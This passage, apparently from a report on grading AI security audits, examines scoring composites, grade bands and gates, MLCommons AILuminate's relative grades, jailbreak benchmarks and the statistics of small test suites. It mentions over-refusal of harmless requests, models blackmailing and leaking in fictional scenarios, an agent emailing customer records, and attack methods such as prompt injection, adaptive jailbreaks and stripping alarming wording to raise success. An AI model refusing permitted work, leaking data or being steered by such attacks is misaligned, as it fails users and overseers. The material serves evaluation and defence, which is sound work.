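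More knowledgeable models did not consistently behave better in the audit's other tests. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But more knowledgeable models tended to do somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40 models, a change that chance could explain.

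Lack of capability can also raise a score. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm result of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, at 0.89 out of 1, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused the tasks or tried and failed at them, and the score does not distinguish the two. On InjecAgent, a test of indirect prompt injection, the same model gave usable output in only 116 of 300 cases and withstood 32% of the attacks in those cases. Its score would be 74% if every unusable output counted as safe, and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack.

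A good AgentHarm score may also come from blanket refusal. Claude 3 Haiku had the second-best score, 0.81, and refused 60% of the harmless but alarming-looking requests in a separate test. Across 17 models, however, Wang and colleagues found no correlation between AgentHarm scores and over-refusal after they controlled for knowledge. The sample is small, and the result doesn't contradict the strong trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in ordinary question-and-answer tests. But it suggests that an issuer shouldn't assume the same trade-off holds for agents.

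A small sample at first misled Wang and colleagues. Among seven models, those that recognised safe records well on R-Judge seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An issuer that tests only a handful of products before deciding which categories belong together could easily base its composite on a chance correlation.

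The most encouraging result is a correlation of 0.72, after allowing for knowledge, between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks on a different benchmark. With only 19 models, though, the plausible range runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure nearly the same thing, whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a composite of the two would have a fairly clear meaning, unlike an average of all four benchmarks.

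### Counting documentation and reputation

Some issuers include qualities of the vendor rather than the product. RiskRubric's original grades for models include pillars for transparency and reputation. The AIQ Score, as Shashoua (2026) describes it, rates an organisation's use of AI from 0 to 200 on five aspects: technical robustness, strategic alignment, oversight and accountability, compliance, and education. The score may be a useful measure of how well a company governs its AI, but it would be a poor guide to how well any one system withstands an attack.

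There is a case for counting documentation, a vendor's record and its openness in a security grade. An audit covers only the attacks its auditor thought of, on one occasion. Documents can cover what those attacks don't test, such as whether anyone would notice a break-in, and a vendor's record may indicate how quickly it will fix the next flaw. Openness matters because a buyer cannot rely on a defence that nobody outside the vendor can examine. Adversa AI argues that capping the credit for unverified controls shifts the burden of proof to vendors and rewards them for being open.

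The case against adding unlike qualities is that describing a control is easier than building one. Adversa AI's own report says that well-resourced vendors often document guardrails that flag an attack without blocking it, so counting controls favours the vendors that document the most. The report also finds that, with monitoring excluded, vendors' compliance certificates have almost no correlation with the other four defence factors. It advises readers to treat a product with a clean record as unexamined rather than safe. An obscure product may have no published flaws because no researcher has looked at it.

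I find the case against adding these qualities stronger where they earn points, because points for one can then offset weakness in another. AIRQ's methodology excludes certificates from the score on the grounds that mixing organisational and technical measures makes both less meaningful, yet it requires a certificate for the top mark in monitoring. For the powerful agent in the earlier table, one more defence point is worth 0.79 on the composite. A certificate that raised *D* from 6 to 7 would also move that agent from the "Exposed Giants" quadrant to "Fortified Leaders", without any change to the product.

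The methodology is also inconsistent about documentation. Its table of evidence allows 2 points for a control that the vendor documents in technical detail, but another rule limits closed-source agents with strong, unverifiable controls to 1 point per control. For a closed-source agent with *A* = 6, *B* = 6 and good documentation of all five controls, the first rule gives *D* = 10 and a score of 7.40, and the second gives *D* = 5 and a score of 5.06. Publishing both scores would be more useful than choosing one, since the gap shows how much the score depends on the vendor's unverified claims.

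An issuer can also use documentation as a gate, for example by withholding the top grade from any agent whose vendor does not publish how it isolates the code the agent runs. This still penalizes secrecy, but good documentation cannot offset successful attacks.

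## Turning a number into a letter

Issuers convert a composite score into a letter by setting boundaries between grades. Most fix these boundaries in advance, but MLCommons bases most of its boundaries on how well other systems perform. Some issuers also add gates that cap the grade regardless of the score.

### Grade bands

Two 2026 documents from the Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric work set different grade boundaries. In the specification for agents, a B starts at 80 and a C at about 70. In the benchmark suite, a B starts at 75 and a C at 60. An agent that scores 76 therefore gets a C under the specification and a B under the suite.

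The specification is the March 2026 draft described earlier, which may not be in use. The benchmark suite is a separate document with its own grading rules. The letters on RiskRubric's live report card may not be based on either set of boundaries.

With equal weights, as calculated earlier, a version of the example agent that withstands only one in ten prompt-injection attacks also scores 76. Most people would be surprised to see it get a B.

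Bands can also hide progress. Suppose an agent withstands 120 of 200 equally weighted attacks, for a score of 60, a C by the suite's bands. Its developer could fix 29 of the 80 failures and still have a C, because 149 out of 200 is 74.5. The thirtieth fix would bring a B. A buyer who sees only letters would think the first 29 fixes achieved nothing and the last one made the agent noticeably safer.

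Narrower bands, such as B+ and B−, lose less information. They also create more boundaries for a score to cross by chance.

Starting a B at 75 or at 80 is arbitrary. Both cutoffs look like school marks, and nothing about AI agents makes a score of 80 acceptable and a score of 79 doubtful. A boundary means more if it comes from a decision that someone has to make. Suppose a company would let an agent issue refunds only if it withstood at least 95% of attacks on the refund tool. Then 95 is a sensible boundary for that company and that category, but it would be much harder to defend for a composite score, in which the refund tool is one part among many.

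### Gates

With gates, the final grade is the lowest of several grades:

final grade = the lowest of (the grade from the band, the limit from gate 1, the limit from gate 2, …)

The RiskRubric benchmark suite scores each test from 0 to 3 and has two kinds of gates. One sets a minimum average score for each category, and the other limits how many individual tests may score zero.

A system could get full marks on every test except those for code execution, and score zero on all of those. Code execution has 12% of the weight, so the composite is 88, which is a B by band. The category minimum lowers the grade to an F, which seems right for a system that lets attackers run any code they like. No reasonable weight would have produced an F, because code execution would need more than 40% of the weight for the arithmetic mean alone to fall below 60.

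The example audit uses different tests from the suite's, but we can grade its results by analogy if we count each attack withstood as 3 and each successful attack as 0. The composite is 96, which falls in the A band. Every category easily passes its minimum, since even prompt injection averages 2.7 out of 3. But the audit contains eight zeros, too many for an A or a B, so the agent gets a C.

A C may be fair for an agent that emailed customer records to a stranger, but the gate depends only on the number of zeros, so eight rude replies would have had the same effect. Like any limit on failed tests, the gate is also easier to pass in a short audit. An agent that fails 4% of attacks would be expected to get eight zeros in 200 tests but only two in 50.

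The suite states its grade conditions in two lists, which contradict each other when a category's average falls between 1.0 and 1.5. Suppose a system gets full marks everywhere except on ten code-execution tests, where it scores 1 on eight and 2 on the other two. Its average for that category is 1.2, its composite is 92.8, and it has no zeros. Two careful auditors could give this system different grades by following different lists. A single table with one row for each grade would remove the problem, if the alliance decides which list it meant.

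Gates are much older than AI audits. SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades the encryption of web servers. It calculates a numerical score, converts it to a letter, and then caps the letter if the server has certain faults. Since 2020, for example, a server that still accepts TLS 1.0 or 1.1, obsolete versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, can get no better than a B. The cap lowered some servers from an A to a B even though their settings hadn't changed.

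A server either accepts a TLS 1.0 connection or refuses it, so two scanners should agree, and the owner can usually fix the fault by changing a setting. Gates in an AI audit are often less reliable because they rest on a judge's opinion of a reply, a severity label, or whether an attack happened to work that day. As with Giskard's grades, one false alarm can therefore lower the grade by a whole letter, here by producing one more zero than the limit allows.

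A gate also removes the rest of the audit's findings from the grade. The system with the F for code execution may be excellent at everything else, and a company that planned to switch code execution off would want to know that. An issuer can print both grades and the reason for the difference, such as "B by score, limited to F by code execution".

### Grading against other systems

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has no gates, and four of its five grades depend on how a chatbot compares with other chatbots. It grades safety rather than security, using prompts that imitate a naive or moderately knowledgeable user asking for something harmful. Each conversation is one prompt and one reply. *AILuminate* warns that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get violating replies substantially more often.

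The benchmark starts from the percentage of replies that violate its standard:

*S* = 100 × violating replies / all replies

It then divides the system's percentage by that of a reference system:

*S*\* = *S* of the system / *S* of the reference

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies violate the standard |
| Very Good | *S*\* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S*\* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
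| Fair | *S*\* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | *S*\* is 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The reference is the *worse* of their two results, both overall and for each hazard, so at least two accessible models are certain to get a Good or better.

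Using the worse result as the reference can raise a model's grade by a whole level. MLCommons' list of English grades, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, gives Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b a Very Good. If the reference came from the models on that list, Gemma must have produced at most half as many violating replies as the second-best accessible model. If MLCommons had used the better result instead, every system's *S*\* would have at least doubled. The second-best model would have had an *S*\* of at least 2 and a grade of Fair instead of Good.

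*AILuminate* argues for grading this way partly because it ties the grades to what developers can achieve with present technology. This is an advantage over the bands above, because "about as safe as the best small open models" gives readers a point of comparison that "75 out of 100" lacks.

The judge's bias is another reason to use a ratio. MLCommons uses a group of language models as its judge and designed it to miss as few violations as possible, even though this produces many false alarms. *AILuminate* argues that this bias largely cancels because the same judge also examined the reference models, so the bias affects both numbers in the ratio.

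Some of the judge's errors cancel out. If it misses a fifth of the violations by every system, both percentages fall by a fifth and *S*\* stays the same. False alarms don't cancel out, because they add to both percentages, which moves *S*\* towards 1 and the grade towards Good. Suppose that 2% of a system's replies and 5% of the reference's replies actually violate the standard, and that the judge catches all of them but also flags 10% of safe replies. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 14.5%, so *S*\* is 0.81 instead of 0.4, and the system gets a Good instead of a Very Good. With the same judge, a system that violates the standard 20% of the time would get an *S*\* of 1.93 and a Fair, instead of a 4 and a Poor.

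False alarms from the judge also make the top grade, Excellent, very hard to reach, because its cut-off is fixed. The official test has about 12,000 prompts, and a system can have at most 12 violating replies to earn an Excellent. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would find about 120 violations in a perfect system. No system earned an Excellent in the original safety results or the early jailbreak results. Part of the reason is surely that chatbots do give harmful answers, but a grade that a perfect system could miss is a doubtful target. MLCommons has people check a small share of the verdicts, but these checks would solve the problem only if they corrected nearly all the false alarms.

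### The same rate, different grades

AILuminate also grades each hazard against its own reference, so the cut-offs vary by hazard. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, shows the cut-offs. A model gets a Good for hate if 5.6% to 16.7% of its replies are violating, while the range for indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, is 12.2% to 36.6%.

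A chatbot that gives violating replies to 20% of the prompts for each hazard would therefore get a Fair for hate and a Good for weapons, because the reference models did worse on the weapons prompts and so set a lower standard. This is consistent with what the grade measures, but most buyers would want the stricter standard for weapons, since help with a weapon can do far more damage than a hateful reply. The two sets of prompts may also differ in difficulty, which relative grading partly allows for.

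MLCommons computes the overall grade from the pooled replies to all the prompts, not from the twelve hazard grades, so low violation rates on some hazards can offset a high rate on another. If each hazard had the same number of prompts, a chatbot with 10% violating replies on eleven hazards and 75% on weapons would have an overall rate of 15.4%. It would get a Poor for weapons but an overall Good if the reference rate were anywhere between 11% and 30%. MLCommons does publish the hazard grades, so a buyer who checks them would see the Poor. A rule such as "no overall Good with a Poor for any hazard" would make the overall grade reflect it too.

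### When the reference changes and the system does not

A relative grade can go up or down without any change in the product. Take a chatbot that gives violating replies to 10% of prompts, and change only the reference:

| Reference's violating replies | *S*\* | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | Very Good |
| 15.4% | 0.65 | Good |
| 6% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 3% | 3.33 | Poor |

MLCommons intends some of this. In *AILuminate*, it expects the reference to improve over time and to raise the general standard of safety as it does. Car-safety ratings become stricter for similar reasons, and a developer that doesn't improve while others do should arguably lose its grade. But an old grade doesn't change on the page where a buyer finds it. The English list covers models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Very Good on that list is relative to the small open models of that time.

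Grades in different languages already use different references. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* is a trial report on an unnamed system tested in Chinese. On its scale, a system gets a Good for indiscriminate weapons if 29.8% to 89.5% of its replies violate the standard, which implies a reference of about 60%. A chatbot that violated the standard on half of the weapons prompts would get a Good on this scale and a Fair on the English one.

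On the Chinese scale, no chatbot could get a Poor, the lowest grade, for nine of the twelve hazards. A Poor requires three times the reference's rate of violating replies, which is impossible once the reference's rate exceeds 33.3%. A chatbot that gave a violating reply to every weapons prompt would do so only 1.7 times as often as the reference, so it would get a Fair. MLCommons labels this benchmark a work in progress, and its grades are not suitable for choosing a product. But the flaw comes from the ratio, so it would recur in any test on which the reference models do badly enough. A fixed limit for Poor, like the one for Excellent, would prevent it.

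The published English and French grades rank two systems in opposite orders. In English, Gemma 2 9b has Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation (a filter on its replies) has Good. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Gemma Good and the moderated Mistral Large Very Good. A change of reference can't explain this by itself, because dividing the same violation rates by a new reference could change the systems' grades but not their order. At least one of the systems must have behaved, or been judged, differently in French.

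NVIDIA's scanner garak also compares a model with a pool of others, alongside its ordinary pass rates. It expresses the comparison as a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) a result lies from the average:

*Z* = (model's pass rate − average pass rate of the pool) / standard deviation of the pool

Suppose a model passes 90% of a group of tests. In a pool with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, its Z-score is +1, which is well above average. The same 90% gives a Z-score of −1 in a newer pool with an average of 94% and a standard deviation of 4 points.

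Like min-max scaling, a Z-score exaggerates small differences when the models in the pool score nearly the same. AILuminate's ratio exaggerates small differences too when violation rates are low. A chatbot with 0.6% violating replies would get a Poor if the reference had 0.2%, even though 99.4% of the chatbot's replies were acceptable.

Relative grades are useful for choosing between products at one moment, but much less useful for tracking one product over time, unless the issuer grades each new version against both the old reference and the current one. A developer whose grade fell could then tell whether its product got worse or the competition got better.

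### Safety grades under attack

MLCommons has a separate benchmark for attacks and describes version 0.5 as a measure of the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety under normal conditions and its safety during jailbreak attempts. Testers send harmful requests first in plain form and then with jailbreaks, and the safety benchmark's grading rules apply to both sets of results.

A safety grade is a poor substitute for a security grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 unnamed systems. Three were graded Very Good on plain requests, but none did better than Good under attack. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 systems, 29 by one grade and six by two, five of them from Good to Poor.

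The size of these drops depends on which reference MLCommons used. It prints the same cut-offs (7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%) beside both of a system's grades, which implies a single reference of about 15.4%. On that scale, a system with 12% violating replies gets a Good, and jailbreaks that doubled the rate to 24% would lower it to a Fair. If MLCommons had attacked the reference models too and their rate had also doubled, *S*\* would still be 0.78 and the system would keep its Good. The fixed reference is better for a security benchmark, because otherwise an attack that doubled every system's rate would leave every grade unchanged.

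Even so, a system that keeps its grade under attack is not necessarily a secure one. Compare two invented systems on the same cut-offs:

| System | Plain requests | With jailbreaks | Gap | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 10 points | Very Good to Good |
| B | 30% | 35% | 5 points | Fair to Fair |

System B keeps its grade, yet an attacker is almost three times as likely to succeed against it. Its gap is smaller because it was less safe to begin with. A system already graded Poor cannot drop further, so the four systems whose grades did not fall in the MLCommons results may include some of the weakest.

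The newest edition, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), released in October, points out that a system with a weaker baseline may degrade less under attack, and that some systems may improve on their baseline. It therefore treats baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. For a buyer worried about attackers, the rate under attack is the first figure to check, since that is what the attackers will face. The gap is more useful to a developer, because a large one suggests that the model's training against harmful requests works but is easy to get around.

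Any fixed set of jailbreaks will probably understate the rate under attack. *AILuminate* describes an exploratory study in which the testing company PRISM Eval let software adapt its prompts to the target. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Under the version 0.5 cut-offs, a rate of 8% would be graded Good and 78% would be graded Poor.

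## How many tests a grade rests on

The example agent withstood 45 of 50 prompt-injection attacks, or 90%. That earns an A on a scale where an A starts at 90% and a B at 80%. One more failure would have lowered the grade to a B, and the agent could easily have failed once more if the auditor had chosen a different set of 50 similar attacks.

### The margin of error around a pass rate

The 50 cases are a sample of the attacks that the same auditor could have written. Let θ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of all those attacks that the agent would withstand. If the auditor draws *n* cases independently, the measured pass rate varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of

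√(θ(1 − θ)/*n*)

With θ = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tests.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate, θ, in 95% of samples. The textbook method extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the measured rate, *p̂*, and uses *p̂* in place of θ to calculate the standard deviation. For 45 out of 50, it gives 82% to 98%. For tool misuse, where the agent withstood all 50 attacks, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 50 tests can prove the agent withstands every attack.

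Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the textbook method also fails in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 tests, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

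For 45 out of 50, the Wilson interval is about 79% to 96%, so the data are compatible with a C, a B or an A. For tool misuse, it is 93% to 100%. Wilson intervals also did better in the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). With 50 pass-or-fail tests, they contained the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 88% for a close relative of the textbook method. With 15 tests, the figures were 96% and 72%.

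The agent's overall result, 192 out of 200, has an interval of about 92% to 98%. That whole range earns an A, so the overall grade is much more certain than the grade for prompt injection. An auditor needs about 400 tests in that category alone to measure a pass rate near 90% to within three points either way. Few suites are that large. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a whole set of harmful prompts at 100 to 500 and cites studies that used as few as 40.

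### The chance of a wrong letter

Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 85%, in the middle of the B band. To score at least 90% on 20 tests, it can fail no more than two. The probability of that is

0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ + 190 × 0.15² × 0.85¹⁸ = 0.40

so the system has a 40% chance of an A it doesn't deserve. The same calculation for other letters and suite sizes gives:

| Tests | Gets an A | Gets a B | Gets a C or lower |
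|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 42% | 17% |
| 50 | 22% | 66% | 12% |
| 200 | 3% | 95% | 2% |

With 20 tests, the wrong letter is more likely than the right one.

A larger suite helps much less when the true rate is close to a boundary. A system that withstands 89% of attacks should get a B, but it has about a 38% chance of an A on 200 tests and still about 17% on 1,000. More testing can't remove this problem, but an issuer can print the interval beside the letter to show buyers which other grades were plausible.

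Chance has a larger effect on a gate that allows no failed tests. A system that fails 1% of tests will pass *n* in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 tests and 5% for 300.

An issuer could stop the gate from favouring short suites by basing it on the confidence interval, for example by requiring 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. Passing all 100 tests in a short suite would not be enough, because a system with a failure rate of almost 3% would do so 5% of the time. One failure in 300 tests would be enough, since it rules out rates above about 1.6%, so the longer audit would help the vendor.

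### What a clean sheet proves

If a system fails a fraction *p* of attacks, its chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean sheet leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 30 tests, the bound is 9.5%. A system that lets through nearly one attack in ten could therefore pass all 30, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

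*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 tests gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. For an agent that handles thousands of messages a day, that would be reassuring about rude replies but not about leaks of customer records. Kaur works at a security firm, APIsec Research Labs, but readers can check the mathematics, which Kaur calls elementary, with a calculator.

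The more original part of the paper asks how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model's failure rate is some worrying figure *p* or that it is half of that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. For a clean sheet it is

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds, so a Λ of 1 means the result was no evidence either way. With 520 prompts and *p* = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and a buyer who began with a 50% chance that the model had the worrying rate should lower that to about 44%. With *p* = 1%, Λ is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%, so a result with no failures is good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

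Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts that a model must pass without a failure:

| Effect on the odds of the worrying rate | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
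| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on how bad each mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, the bottom row applies if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. If the worrying failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a benchmark of that size with no failures cannot halve the odds that the model fails at that rate rather than half as often. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The cut-off would drop to about 0.7 in 100,000 if the alternative were a model that never fails, but this makes little difference to the conclusion because existing suites are far too small in either case.

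A clean sheet is also stronger evidence than a single failure when the riskier model's failure rate is above a threshold, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and falls in inverse proportion to the number of prompts. I think this result is easy to misread. Between 0.133% and 0.267%, the clean sheet outweighs a single failure that favors the riskier hypothesis. Above 0.267%, a single failure also favors the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would probably have failed more often. Kaur's main example is a rate of 1%, where a clean sheet carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. At that rate the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 and the safer one between two and three times, so both results favor the safer hypothesis.

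The comparison also concerns how *often* a model fails. As Kaur points out, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour, and no number of passes can rule that capability out. The example agent's leak is evidence of this kind, even if the agent later passes 10,000 tests.

Skilled attackers can get much more evidence from far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, that result is as strong evidence of safety as the model passing about 4,400 prompts in a row, when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the expert sends, because each attempt builds on the last. If the campaign also broke 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model would be no evidence of safety. A high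 attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a red team's failure to break a product is strong evidence that the product is safe.

### When 50 tests are worth 26

All these calculations assume independent tests. Ten rewordings of one attack are not independent, because an agent that withstands one will probably withstand the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

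effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of tests in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the example's 50 injection cases were five groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9, and the 50 cases would carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. The interval around the 90% pass rate would widen from 79–96% to roughly 73–97%.

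Real suites contain many near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity of AdvBench's prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of the prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another prompt. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no match, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. The 0.57% bound for zero failures on AdvBench is therefore too optimistic. If the 520 prompts carried as much information as 200 independent ones, the bound would be about 1.5%.

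The effect of redundant prompts varies a lot between suites. Of the 200 harmful queries in *FUSE* (2026), 38 are redundant, so an interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of only 1.11. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts in four of garak's test sets by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

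Llewellyn and colleagues then grouped similar prompts and gave each group equal weight. For a set of attacks that use terminal control codes, this changed the success rates against two small, old models from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%. Most of the apparent gap between the models therefore came from which attacks the suite happened to repeat.

Repeating the same cases doesn't solve the problem either, because ten attempts at each of 50 attacks produce 500 verdicts but still cover only 50 attacks. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that failed (0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

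### Why the same audit gives different results twice

An auditor who reruns an audit without changing anything may get a different score, even with the model's temperature set to zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, five times each at every temperature setting. At temperature zero, one of the models gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests. Larsen says the likely cause is rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the model. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) investigates whether the number of requests a server handles together can make a model answer a borderline prompt it would otherwise refuse. Its evidence supports only a narrow claim about particular models.

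Audit results can also vary because another model writes the attacks. *Agentic Security* reports that two customers of an AI-driven security scanner reran it on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. Each run involves a long series of decisions. If each of 200 decisions has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way, two runs have at most a 13% chance of matching at every step (0.99²⁰⁰). Lowering the temperature helps a little, but the number of decisions matters more. Two runs can still reach similar findings by different routes.

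Larsen classed each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of requests got different labels across the five runs at temperature zero, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes were only from a refusal to a hedged answer, and others occurred because the judge occasionally labelled identical replies differently. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

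Changes like these can largely cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose 40 of an audit's 200 cases were coin flips and the other 160 never changed. The number of passes would have a standard deviation of about three, or 1.6 percentage points. With only ten cases, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. Published measurements fit this pattern:

| Source | Size of test | Variation between runs |
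|---|---|---|
| *The Great Pretender* | 10 prompts | Up to 20 points in most set-ups, 50 in the worst |
| *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents* | Probably 6 or 10 tasks | Standard deviation of 0 to 11.5 points |
| *PASTABench* | 1,139 cases | Standard deviation mostly below 1 point, at most 1.22 |

The top row comes from *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), which reran four jailbreaking methods with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) used a language model to try to trick agents built on GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3-8B, and ran each of six combinations of model and scenario three times. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks beside these results, but the averages and deviations match what six or ten tasks would produce. *PASTABench* (2026) tests whether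 models step in at the right moment when an agent's actions turn unsafe, and its developers reran seven models eight times.

Scores on ordinary agent benchmarks also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. That is enough to change the letter grade of a product within a few points of a boundary. But *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports that its overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable when researchers ran 60 attack cases three times on one agent.

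Consistent results across reruns can be falsely reassuring, because reruns measure only part of the error. If the example agent always withstood the same 45 injection attacks and always failed the other five, every rerun would give 90%. The interval of 79% to 96% would still apply, because a different 50 attacks could have given a different result. An auditor can reduce that uncertainty by writing new attacks, since repeating old ones reduces only the variation between runs.

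Repeating a test still helps find rare failures. An average can hide them, so *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends also reporting the worst result, the variance and the frequency of critical failures.

### Attacks that the suite does not contain

A confidence interval applies only to attacks like those in the suite. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a model fails only on a kind of input that the tests almost never include and attackers almost always use. The model could pass any number of tests, and attackers would still succeed nearly every time. A buyer who applies the 79–96% interval to real attacks on the example agent has to assume that real attackers choose their methods much as the auditor did.

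That assumption can be badly wrong even when only the wording of the requests changes. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language from AdvBench's requests but kept the harmful intent, the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the messages came from ordinary users, and attacks should differ from ordinary use. A fairer test would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

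## Comparing audits run with different suites and configurations

Suppose one auditor gives product X an A and another gives product Y a C. The margins of error around the two scores can't show which product is safer, because each covers only attacks like those in its own suite. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The same conditions apply to grades, which are based on those rates.

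### The two conditions

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack would succeed, which the auditor can't observe directly. That probability depends on the attackers' harmful goals, what counts as success, and circumstances such as how much the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. Comparing two systems by their rates requires two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be comparable, so that a difference between them would be evidence that one system is safer. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own probability.

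Chouldechova and colleagues liken violating the first condition to running a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless.

To meet the first condition, the auditors of products X and Y must have used similar attacks, given the attacker the same access and number of attempts, and counted the same things as failures. They must also have turned scores into letters by the same rules, since a score of 76 is a B in one RiskRubric document and a C in another.

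Much of the second condition concerns the judge, and using the same judge for both products isn't enough to meet it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which measured success rates fell as models' replies got longer, possibly because judges make different mistakes on longer text. Other researchers found that language models acting as judges favour their own writing. Some jailbreaks add strings of gibberish to a request, and the model may answer with nonsense that the judge mistakes for a harmful reply. Auditors should therefore report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack. They often need detailed logs of the original tests to correct problems they discover later.

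### How the harness changes a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how far a score depends on the software that runs the test. They gave ten language models, four of them built for security work, eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in all. They divided each benchmark into five stages: the questions, the prompt, the settings for generating a reply, the method of reading and scoring the answer, and the way of combining scores. Where they could, they changed one setting and left the rest alone. Some of the results were:

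| Benchmark and model | What changed | First score | Second score |
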